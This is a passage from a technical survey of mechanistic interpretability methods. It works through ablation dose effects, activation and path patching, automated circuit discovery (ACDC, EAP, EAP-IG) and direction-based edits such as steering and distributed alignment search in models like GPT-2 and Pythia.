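A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the average, 3, gives a dose of 0 on both. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, far beyond the −1 that would swap the two values. On the false statement it gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it.

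Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later direction $r$, usually a single MLP neuron, contributes to the right verdict at each dose. They set the core to the dose, exchanged the activation of $r$ for its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Their law says that this contribution lies on a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

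Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution of $r$ when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ gives the strength and sign of $r$'s response to the core's signal. The paper calls a direction with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because the latter's contribution rises as the signal weakens.

A neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. It should therefore lower the logit difference by 2.95 in the intact model (dose 1), by 1.79 with the core at dose 0, and by 0.63 at dose −1. The measured reductions were about 2.9 in the intact model and 0.5 at dose −1. A researcher who neutralised the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 1.16 logits and might call it a backup, although it still lowers the logit difference and so makes the right answer less likely.

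### How well the law holds

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues count all 68 as following the law, though a non-zero slope doesn't show that the response is a straight line. To test whether it is, they fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the responses at ½ and −½. The predictions' R-squared, the share of the variation they accounted for, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

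The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve predicted them better than the straight line did, and so did joining neighbouring measurements. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, but measurably curved. Each measurement is an average over several hundred statement pairs, which could hide a neuron that switches on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

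Many of the counterweights lower the logit difference in the intact model, as the Qwen neuron does. This is evidence that opposition exists before ablation, and it doesn't depend on the exact shape. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights alone, by comparing the direction in which the core writes with the directions from which a later component reads (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). But this comparison tracks a direction's effect in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to the slope, and it doesn't predict the sign.

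The law fails for most of the responses beyond a full swap, where they level off instead of staying linear, and zero ablation can easily exceed that point. The main experiments cover only one task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights may be different among components in general.

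They repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the backup heads that followed the law had slopes between about −0.02 and −0.13. "Opposition" is a misleading word for some of these backups, because a head can contribute more as the signal weakens without ever having pushed against the answer. Head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues examined, already favours the right name by 0.07 logits in the intact model and by 0.21 once the name movers are removed, though its slope in the dose experiment was too small to distinguish from zero.

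Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that some components are inactive in the intact model and respond only to ablation. Both accounts can therefore be right about different heads.

### How much each route repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its parts. If $D$ is the direct contribution that an ablation removes and $H$ the resulting fall in the logit difference, then

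$$D - H = R + B + N$$

where $R$ is the suppression released by heads that normally push the answer down, $B$ is the change in all the other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from other components and the remainder from normalisation. This division does not settle the dispute over mechanism, because the 0.51 could come from components that switch on or from components that always respond in proportion.

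The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the suppressing heads in the larger model normally subtracted only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller one, so reducing their suppression could restore less. The larger model still had active backups. In a separate test with a larger ablation, preventing selected heads from responding increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

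An ablation that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do much more damage in a large one, even if the removed heads contribute equally in both. Gupta and colleagues tested only indirect-object prompts, so the trend may differ for other tasks.

### Reading an ablation result

A small ablation effect is easier to interpret alongside the component's direct contribution. The three name movers contribute 2.52 logits directly, but removing them lowers the output by only 0.28, which gives them a necessity of 0.11. The model can still produce the behaviour without them, but they account for most of it when they are present. The direct contribution is more useful for understanding what a component does in the intact model, and the ablation effect is more useful for working out how to disable the behaviour.

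It also helps to check the dose that an ablation delivers. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gave both heads a typical dose close to 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9. Part of the difference between two heads' ablation effects may therefore come from unequal doses. The dose varies even more with resample ablation, because it depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. This variation might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test that explanation on Rushing and Nanda's data.

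When another component's contribution rises after an ablation, it may have begun to help or only stopped hindering. Researchers can tell which by checking its contribution in the intact model. They can then repeat the ablation at several partial strengths and plot the response for each prompt to distinguish a component that switches on from one that was responding to the signal all along.

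## Swapping activations between prompts

Ablation removes everything in a component's output that varies with the input, so it cannot show which part of that output the model was using. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head's output might reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the next word should be a place. Activation patching can separate these by swapping in the head's output from a prompt that differs in only one of them. It takes four steps:

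1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that changes one thing, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but replace the chosen component's output with the stored one.
4. Compare the result with the two ordinary runs.

### Two directions

A researcher can copy a component's clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or copy its corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether the component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context, while noising tests whether that output is necessary to keep it.

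To compare results across prompts, researchers usually normalise the effect. If $m$ is the metric, the share of the behaviour that a patch restores is

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference to 3, the patch has restored 75% of it. If inserting the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference to 3, the patch has removed 25% of it. The patched value is 3 in both cases, so readers can't interpret it unless the paper states the direction of the patch.

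The two directions can disagree completely when components are redundant or depend on each other, like components A and B in the earlier example.

| How A and B produce the answer | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | brings the answer back | changes nothing |
| Both must work | changes nothing | destroys the answer |

Restoring a late component can also bring back the behaviour without revealing the components it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to produce "Prize", because the neuron computed that output from clean inputs. Restoring only the head's output fails because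 "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either output in the clean run stops the model from producing "Prize", so patching in this direction identifies both components.

A large restored share can also be misleading. The logit difference might be 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, where the model favours the wrong name. A patch that only disrupted the model's predictions, making both names equally likely, would bring the difference to 0 and count as restoring 50% of the behaviour. As with ablation, checking the two logits separately would reveal this. A patch may also act through pathways that the model does not normally use.

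### The corrupted prompt determines the function tested

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre tests which components respond to the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian tests which respond to the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" tests which help select the fact to give about the landmark. A component that makes the model answer with some place name would behave the same way on all these prompts, so none of the swaps would detect it.

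A single name can matter a lot in the indirect-object task. The clean prompt in the table is again "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Carol | none | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | which name is right, and its position |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | Bob | which name is right, but not its position |
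| Bob and Alice … Bob | Alice | the position of the right name only |

Wang and colleagues used contrasts of this kind to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered prompts, then measured how strongly the model still favoured the name that was correct in the original prompt.

| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Its first mention is in the original place | Its first mention is in the other place |
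|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The original right name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

"Place" here means first or second among the two names in the opening clause. Moving the repeated name's first mention from second place to first, as in "Bob and Alice … Bob" or "Alice and Bob … Alice", lowered the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9. Changing the repeated name to the original prompt's correct answer, with the first mention in the same place, lowered it by about 2. The two effects roughly add up, which is the evidence for the separate position and identity signals mentioned earlier. Ablating the heads could have shown only that they matter. In the upper right cell, the altered prompt ("Bob and Alice … Bob") has the same correct answer as the original, so the model's ordinary logit difference would be about the same on both. The denominator of the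 normalised effect would then be near zero, so the raw values are more useful.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, so they don't have to write a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against this, partly because the result depends on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original work used, the model can still give the right answer, so there is no lost performance to restore.

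Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, patched heads in both directions in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a record of a website's domain name and IP address. The clean prompt asked for one of them, and the corrupted prompt kept the record but asked what category it belonged to. If $y$ is the first token of the right answer and $o_h$ the output of head $h$ at the last position, the two measures are

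$$N(h) = \log p(y \mid \text{clean}) - \log p(y \mid \text{clean},\, o_h \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$$

$$S(h) = \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted},\, o_h \leftarrow \text{clean}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

Because both prompts contain the same record, a high score suggests that the head responds to the request for the address, not just to its presence. Kadir and colleagues then ranked heads by the sum of the two measures, which hides some differences between heads. A head with $N = 2$ and $S = 0$ ties with one that scores 1 on both, although only the second can raise the answer's probability when the question doesn't ask for it.

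They also required that ablating a head hurt retrieval more than it hurt three control tasks on average. This is a useful check for specificity, but a head can pass it even if ablating that head hurts one of the controls more than retrieval.

### The function-vector score

Activation patching can also test whether a head carries a whole task. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model can infer that it should give the opposite and answer "slow". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score for the heads that carry this kind of information. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute it as follows:

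1. Average the head's output over many valid prompts for a task $t$ to get $\bar{a}^{\,t}$.
2. Make corrupted prompts $\tilde{p}$ by shuffling the labels among the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold".
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt with the head's output replaced by $\bar{a}^{\,t}$, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises.

$$S_{FV}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

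For example, if the patch raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.25, the score is 0.15. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

This is a restoring patch that uses the average output over valid prompts instead of the output on a single clean prompt. Averaging largely removes the effect of particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common. The sum of the top heads' average outputs is called a function vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) adds this vector to the model's hidden states to test whether it makes the model perform the task.

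The corrupted prompt again limits what a high score means. Shuffling breaks the link between each word and its label but leaves the labels in the prompt, which still shows that the answers are adjectives. A head that supplied only this information would have little effect on the score.

Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many of them. A head that raises the probability by 0.37 on one task and has no effect on the other 36 gets an average of 0.01. Measuring effects in probabilities rather than logits also affects the average, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Tasks on which the right answer is already fairly likely after shuffling can therefore dominate the average.

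### Testing a single connection

When a researcher patches a head, every later component can respond. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a head that writes the answer itself from one that acts through another head. Path patching makes this distinction by changing what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues did this in four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
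2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted prompt, while holding all other attention heads at their original outputs. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

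The receiver can be the final residual stream, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits, or just the queries, keys or values of a head. A "direct" effect here includes any route through the MLP blocks between sender and receiver, because those blocks respond normally in the third run. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to test claims about any set of paths.

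### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues made corrupted prompts that kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They worked backwards from the output, at each stage looking for heads that affected the components they had already found, then examining what those heads did.

Corrupting the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed each name's early representation through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Corrupting heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, which identified them as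 negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers copied "Alice" rather than "Bob". They concentrated on the name movers' queries because the OV circuits copy whatever the heads attend to, and "Alice" appears before the sentence reveals who receives the drink. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the S-inhibition heads, strongly affected these queries. Corrupting the connections from all four heads to the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "Bob" and less to "Alice".

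The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "Bob", yet their output contains the position of the first one, so some earlier head must have brought that information to the second "Bob". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values found four such heads, which detect the repeated name. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "Bob", and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after it. Patching in outputs from these four heads with an altered position signal had at least 88% of the effect of doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8%.

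Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads' keys depend on previous-token heads, as in the toy transformers described earlier. They identified heads 4.11 and 2.2 by corrupting the connections to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "Bob". Both heads attend mainly to the previous token, and they also had the highest scores for this pattern on random text.

This evidence is stronger than a ranking of heads by importance, because each stage predicts where the next group should act and what it should contain. But all these patches insert corrupted activations, so they can miss redundant heads such as the backup name movers. To find those, Wang and colleagues repeated the first stage with the regular name movers knocked out and selected eight heads with the largest direct effects. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two follow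 the subject, so "backup name mover" is a better description of when these heads matter than of what they compute.

### Testing the whole circuit

A set of well-supported connections may still leave out much of what the model does, so Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is mean-ablated. They computed the means from the three-name prompts, separately for each template, so that the ablation would preserve grammatical information.

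| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$ |
| Minimality | for each component $v$ in $C$, there is a $K$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert$ is large |

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still agree after a researcher removes the same components from both. In the earlier case of two identical circuits running in parallel, one of them alone is faithful but incomplete. If a researcher removes all its components, nothing is left of the claimed circuit, while the full model still works using the other circuit.

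The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the mismatch was small. They then built subsets one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The largest mismatch they found was 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets had in common.

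The circuit does better on minimality. Every component changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$, though this is a low bar because 1% is less than 0.04 logits.

They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, but even tests on random subsets of its heads showed that it was incomplete. Its logit difference may have been so close to the full model's because leaving out heads that push against the right answer can offset the loss of heads that support it.

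### Searching every connection

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. ACDC, the algorithm described earlier, automates the search. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, it deletes a connection $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. It kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

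The method requires one run per connection for each batch of prompts, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The runs must happen in sequence because each decision depends on the graph left by earlier decisions.

ACDC compares each deletion with the current graph, so small increases in divergence can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, deleting 500 connections that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 4.5 in total. The order of testing can also matter. If either of two connections is enough on its own, the algorithm will delete whichever it tests first and keep the other, so the resulting graph is faithful but incomplete.

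ACDC's results also depended on the metric, the threshold and the corrupted prompts. ACDC failed to find the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly by comparing its graphs with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Those circuits contain mistakes, so a mismatch does not always mean the algorithm is wrong.

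### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by estimating what each patch would do. Let $L(a)$ be the metric on the clean prompt when a component's activation is $a$ and everything after it responds normally. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$L(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_a L(a_{\text{clean}})$$

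The last term estimates the effect of the patch. Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The approximation omits higher-order terms, so it is exact if the metric is linear in the activation and less accurate the more nonlinear the metric is.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to connections. A component $v$ reads the sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting only the connection from $u$ to $v$ shifts the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$. The estimated effect is therefore

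$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

with the gradient taken with respect to the input of $v$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked all connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top ones. On two of three tasks, this recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching. EAP can therefore rank connections well without measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results in the same model.

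The gradient estimate fails most obviously where the metric is flat. Suppose the logit difference is $4a$ while an activation $a$ is below 1 and stays at 4 above that. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0. A real patch would lower the logit difference from 4 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. KL divergence always causes this problem because it is at its minimum when the model is intact, where every gradient is therefore zero.

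Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a straight path between the two prompts' embeddings, $x'$ (corrupted) and $x$ (clean):

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

If the activation in the example rises evenly along this path, five steps give it the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these values are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. Multiplying this average by the change in activation, −2, gives an estimated effect of −3.2, much closer to the true −4. More steps would bring the estimate closer still. In a real model, the estimate may not converge to the effect of patching this activation alone, because blending the whole input also changes the other components.

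Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as long as EAP. They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by corrupting every connection outside each circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. EAP-IG's circuits were as faithful as EAP's or more so, though circuits based on real patching were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP's circuits could overlap strongly with a known circuit and still be unfaithful, which may be because a few missing connections are enough to break the computation.

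Gradient estimates can also fail in other ways. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of important components getting scores near zero:

- A head's attention may be saturated, so that a small change in its queries or keys has no effect but a full patch does. The proposed fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for what follows.
- A component's positive and negative effects may nearly cancel. If the true effects are +3 and −2 but the gradient puts the second at −3, the estimate is 0 instead of 1. The fix randomly drops some of the gradients during the backward pass, which makes an exact cancellation less likely.

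The same paper recommends patching random groups of low-scoring components to estimate how large the missed effects could be. This check is useful for any gradient method, since a low score may be an error. A later section covers comparisons between estimated and real patching, which now extend to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | one run per connection | misses redundant components when inserting corrupted activations |
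| ACDC | one run per connection, in sequence | depends on threshold, order and metric |
| EAP | two forward runs and one backward pass | fails where gradients are flat or effects cancel |
| EAP-IG | about five times EAP | remains an approximation |

All four methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists this as a requirement of EAP and EAP-IG, and it makes them hard to use on ordinary text. The paper also says that using KL divergence in EAP-IG has an advantage because researchers often judge the finished circuit by the same measure. This helps the circuit score well but makes a good score weaker as independent evidence. Learned masks can do better than gradients on a standard benchmark, where *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry.

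### How consistent and specific the circuits are

Fast methods let researchers extract circuits for many tasks and compare them. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

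The circuits were found using 1,000 examples of each task and tested on 200 others. EAP-IG scored every attention head and MLP block on each example, and the highest-scoring 10% formed that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

The circuits were consistent across examples of a task. In the median case, the task's circuit contained 88.6% of an example's circuit. The average was 38.5% when the task's circuit included only components found in every example. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%, even without that restriction.

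Most of the circuits were also important to the model's accuracy. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a matched control, by an average of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. Boolean logic was the exception. Its circuits were consistent, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating the controls, so consistency does not show that a circuit is important.

As described earlier, however, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Li and Subramani looked for the task-specific part by splitting each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to one circuit. Removing the shared components usually did the most harm. Removing the components unique to a task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the only exception. When its unique components were removed, addition lost 95%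 of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

The size of the units explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so an example's circuit contains about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the circuits' components were MLP blocks. Since Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks, the circuits for any two tasks must share most of them. This overlap is not evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm, because a single block contains thousands of neurons that can do different things.

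The ablation test is also less selective than the patching used to find the circuits. Patching targets components that carry the difference between two prompts, whereas zero ablation removes a component's entire output. If removing either of two circuits leaves the model unable to answer, the gap between them will be close to zero, even if only one carries information specific to the task. The gap stayed small with mean ablation, but Li and Subramani did not try replacing each component's output with its output on the matching corrupted prompt. That would test more directly whether the task-specific information in a shared component matters.

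The greater specificity of neuron circuits noted earlier did not extend to the indirect-object task, where removing them left accuracy unchanged. This fits the evidence that attention heads do most of the computation for this task. Li and Subramani tested features from a sparse autoencoder only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

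The choice of algorithm affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces ordinary gradients with a modified backward pass. The two algorithms' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Relevance patching's circuits were somewhat more specific, with an average gap of 5.4 percentage points compared with 0.7 for EAP-IG, but removing them did only slightly more damage than removing matched controls. If a component appears in an automatically found circuit, that is therefore a reason to test it by direct patching, with a corrupted prompt that isolates the function being studied.

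## Adding, removing and swapping directions

Activation patching replaces a component's entire output, which can hold several kinds of information. To test just one kind, researchers edit the activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction $v$ in activation space. The projection $v \cdot h$ of an activation $h$ onto that direction measures the concept. For sentiment, the projection would be high on positive words and low on negative ones.

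Researchers obtain directions in three main ways:

- They subtract the average activation for one class of text from the average for another.
- They train a probe and use its weights.
- They search by optimisation for the direction whose edit best changes the output.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods covering all three approaches, using the activations of positive and negative adjectives in GPT-2 small. The directions given by the difference of means and the probe weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.73, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction, so the methods seem to approximate the same direction.

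### Three edits

The table shows each edit applied to $h = (2, 1)$ using the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 2. The swap replaces this value with −1, the projection of another prompt's activation, $h' = (1, -2)$.

| Edit | Formula | Result | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple, here $\alpha = 3$ | $h + \alpha v$ | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Remove the projection | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
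| Swap the projection | $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$ | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

All three edits leave the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ at (0.8, −0.6), but they differ in how plausible the new projection is. Addition can push it to any value, including one that no text produces. Removal sets it to zero, which is outside the natural range if ordinary projections run from 4 to 6. Zero ablation has a similar problem. A swap always uses a value from a real prompt, although that value may never occur together with the rest of the activation.

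### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". Using path patching, they found a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads at the final position read the adjective and verb directly. Others, including heads 7.1 and 7.5, collect the sentiment at the second "movie", where later heads read it.

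To test what the circuit carries, they patched it at the adjective and verb with activations from a prompt of the opposite sentiment. Patching along all directions flipped the model's prediction in 97% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction flipped the prediction in 58.3% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. One direction out of 768 therefore accounts for most of the effect, but the heads also carry relevant information outside that direction.

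Removing a direction can also show where the model stores information. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B, a larger model, on film reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere, even though commas themselves have no sentiment. Replacing the entire activation at commas with its average lowered accuracy by 19 points, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

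### Carrying an edit over to other inputs

A direction that works on the prompts used to find it may have much less effect on other prompts. Tigges and colleagues fitted directions in Pythia-1.4B using their template sentences, then swapped the projections onto those directions within 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The table shows how often the swap reversed the model's prediction.

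| How they found the direction | Template sentences | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Probe weights | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from any layer and the model classified all the selected reviews correctly before the edit. When the optimisation could use three dimensions instead of one, its result on real reviews fell to 39.4%, which suggests that the extra dimensions fitted details of the templates.

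Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, repeated a set of edits in different settings. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question with its answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. Adding a confidence direction at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the stated confidence, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. The same edit one token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could decode confidence there too.

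Patching and ablating whole activations at the line break gave results consistent with the steering results. The line break also played the same role with a numeric confidence scale, on two other datasets and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching again identified the line break, but ablating it alone did not show the effect, apparently because the reasoning text held further copies of the information. The finding is therefore robust, but one fixed direction may not work on every input. An average shift can also hide prompts on which the edit has no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

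### Learning the direction to swap

The optimised directions came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable inside the model, for example that it stores which of two names comes first. For each pair of prompts, the hypothesis predicts the answer the model should give if that variable took its value from the other prompt. If $h$ is the activation on the prompt being edited and $h'$ the activation on the other one, the edit is

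$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h + D\,W h'\big)$$

The matrix $W$ changes the coordinates, and $D$ selects which ones to swap. When $W$ is a rotation and $D$ selects one coordinate, this reduces to the swap in the first table. Training adjusts $W$ to make the predicted answers as likely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the swap produces the predicted answer.

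In the original version, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this choice with a mask value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, learned during training.

A more detailed explanation may exist even when an alignment scores perfectly. The original paper found perfect alignments for two variables, whether objects were equal and whether one word entailed another, but the entailment representation turned out to consist of smaller representations of the individual words.

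### Swaps that work through a silent pathway

DAS scores a direction by whether it produces the right output, regardless of how the model produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. On input $x$, the hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network returns $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

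We now swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The projections differ because the first unit differs, and the edit moves the first two units together. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the run with input 5. The swap produces this output without changing the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

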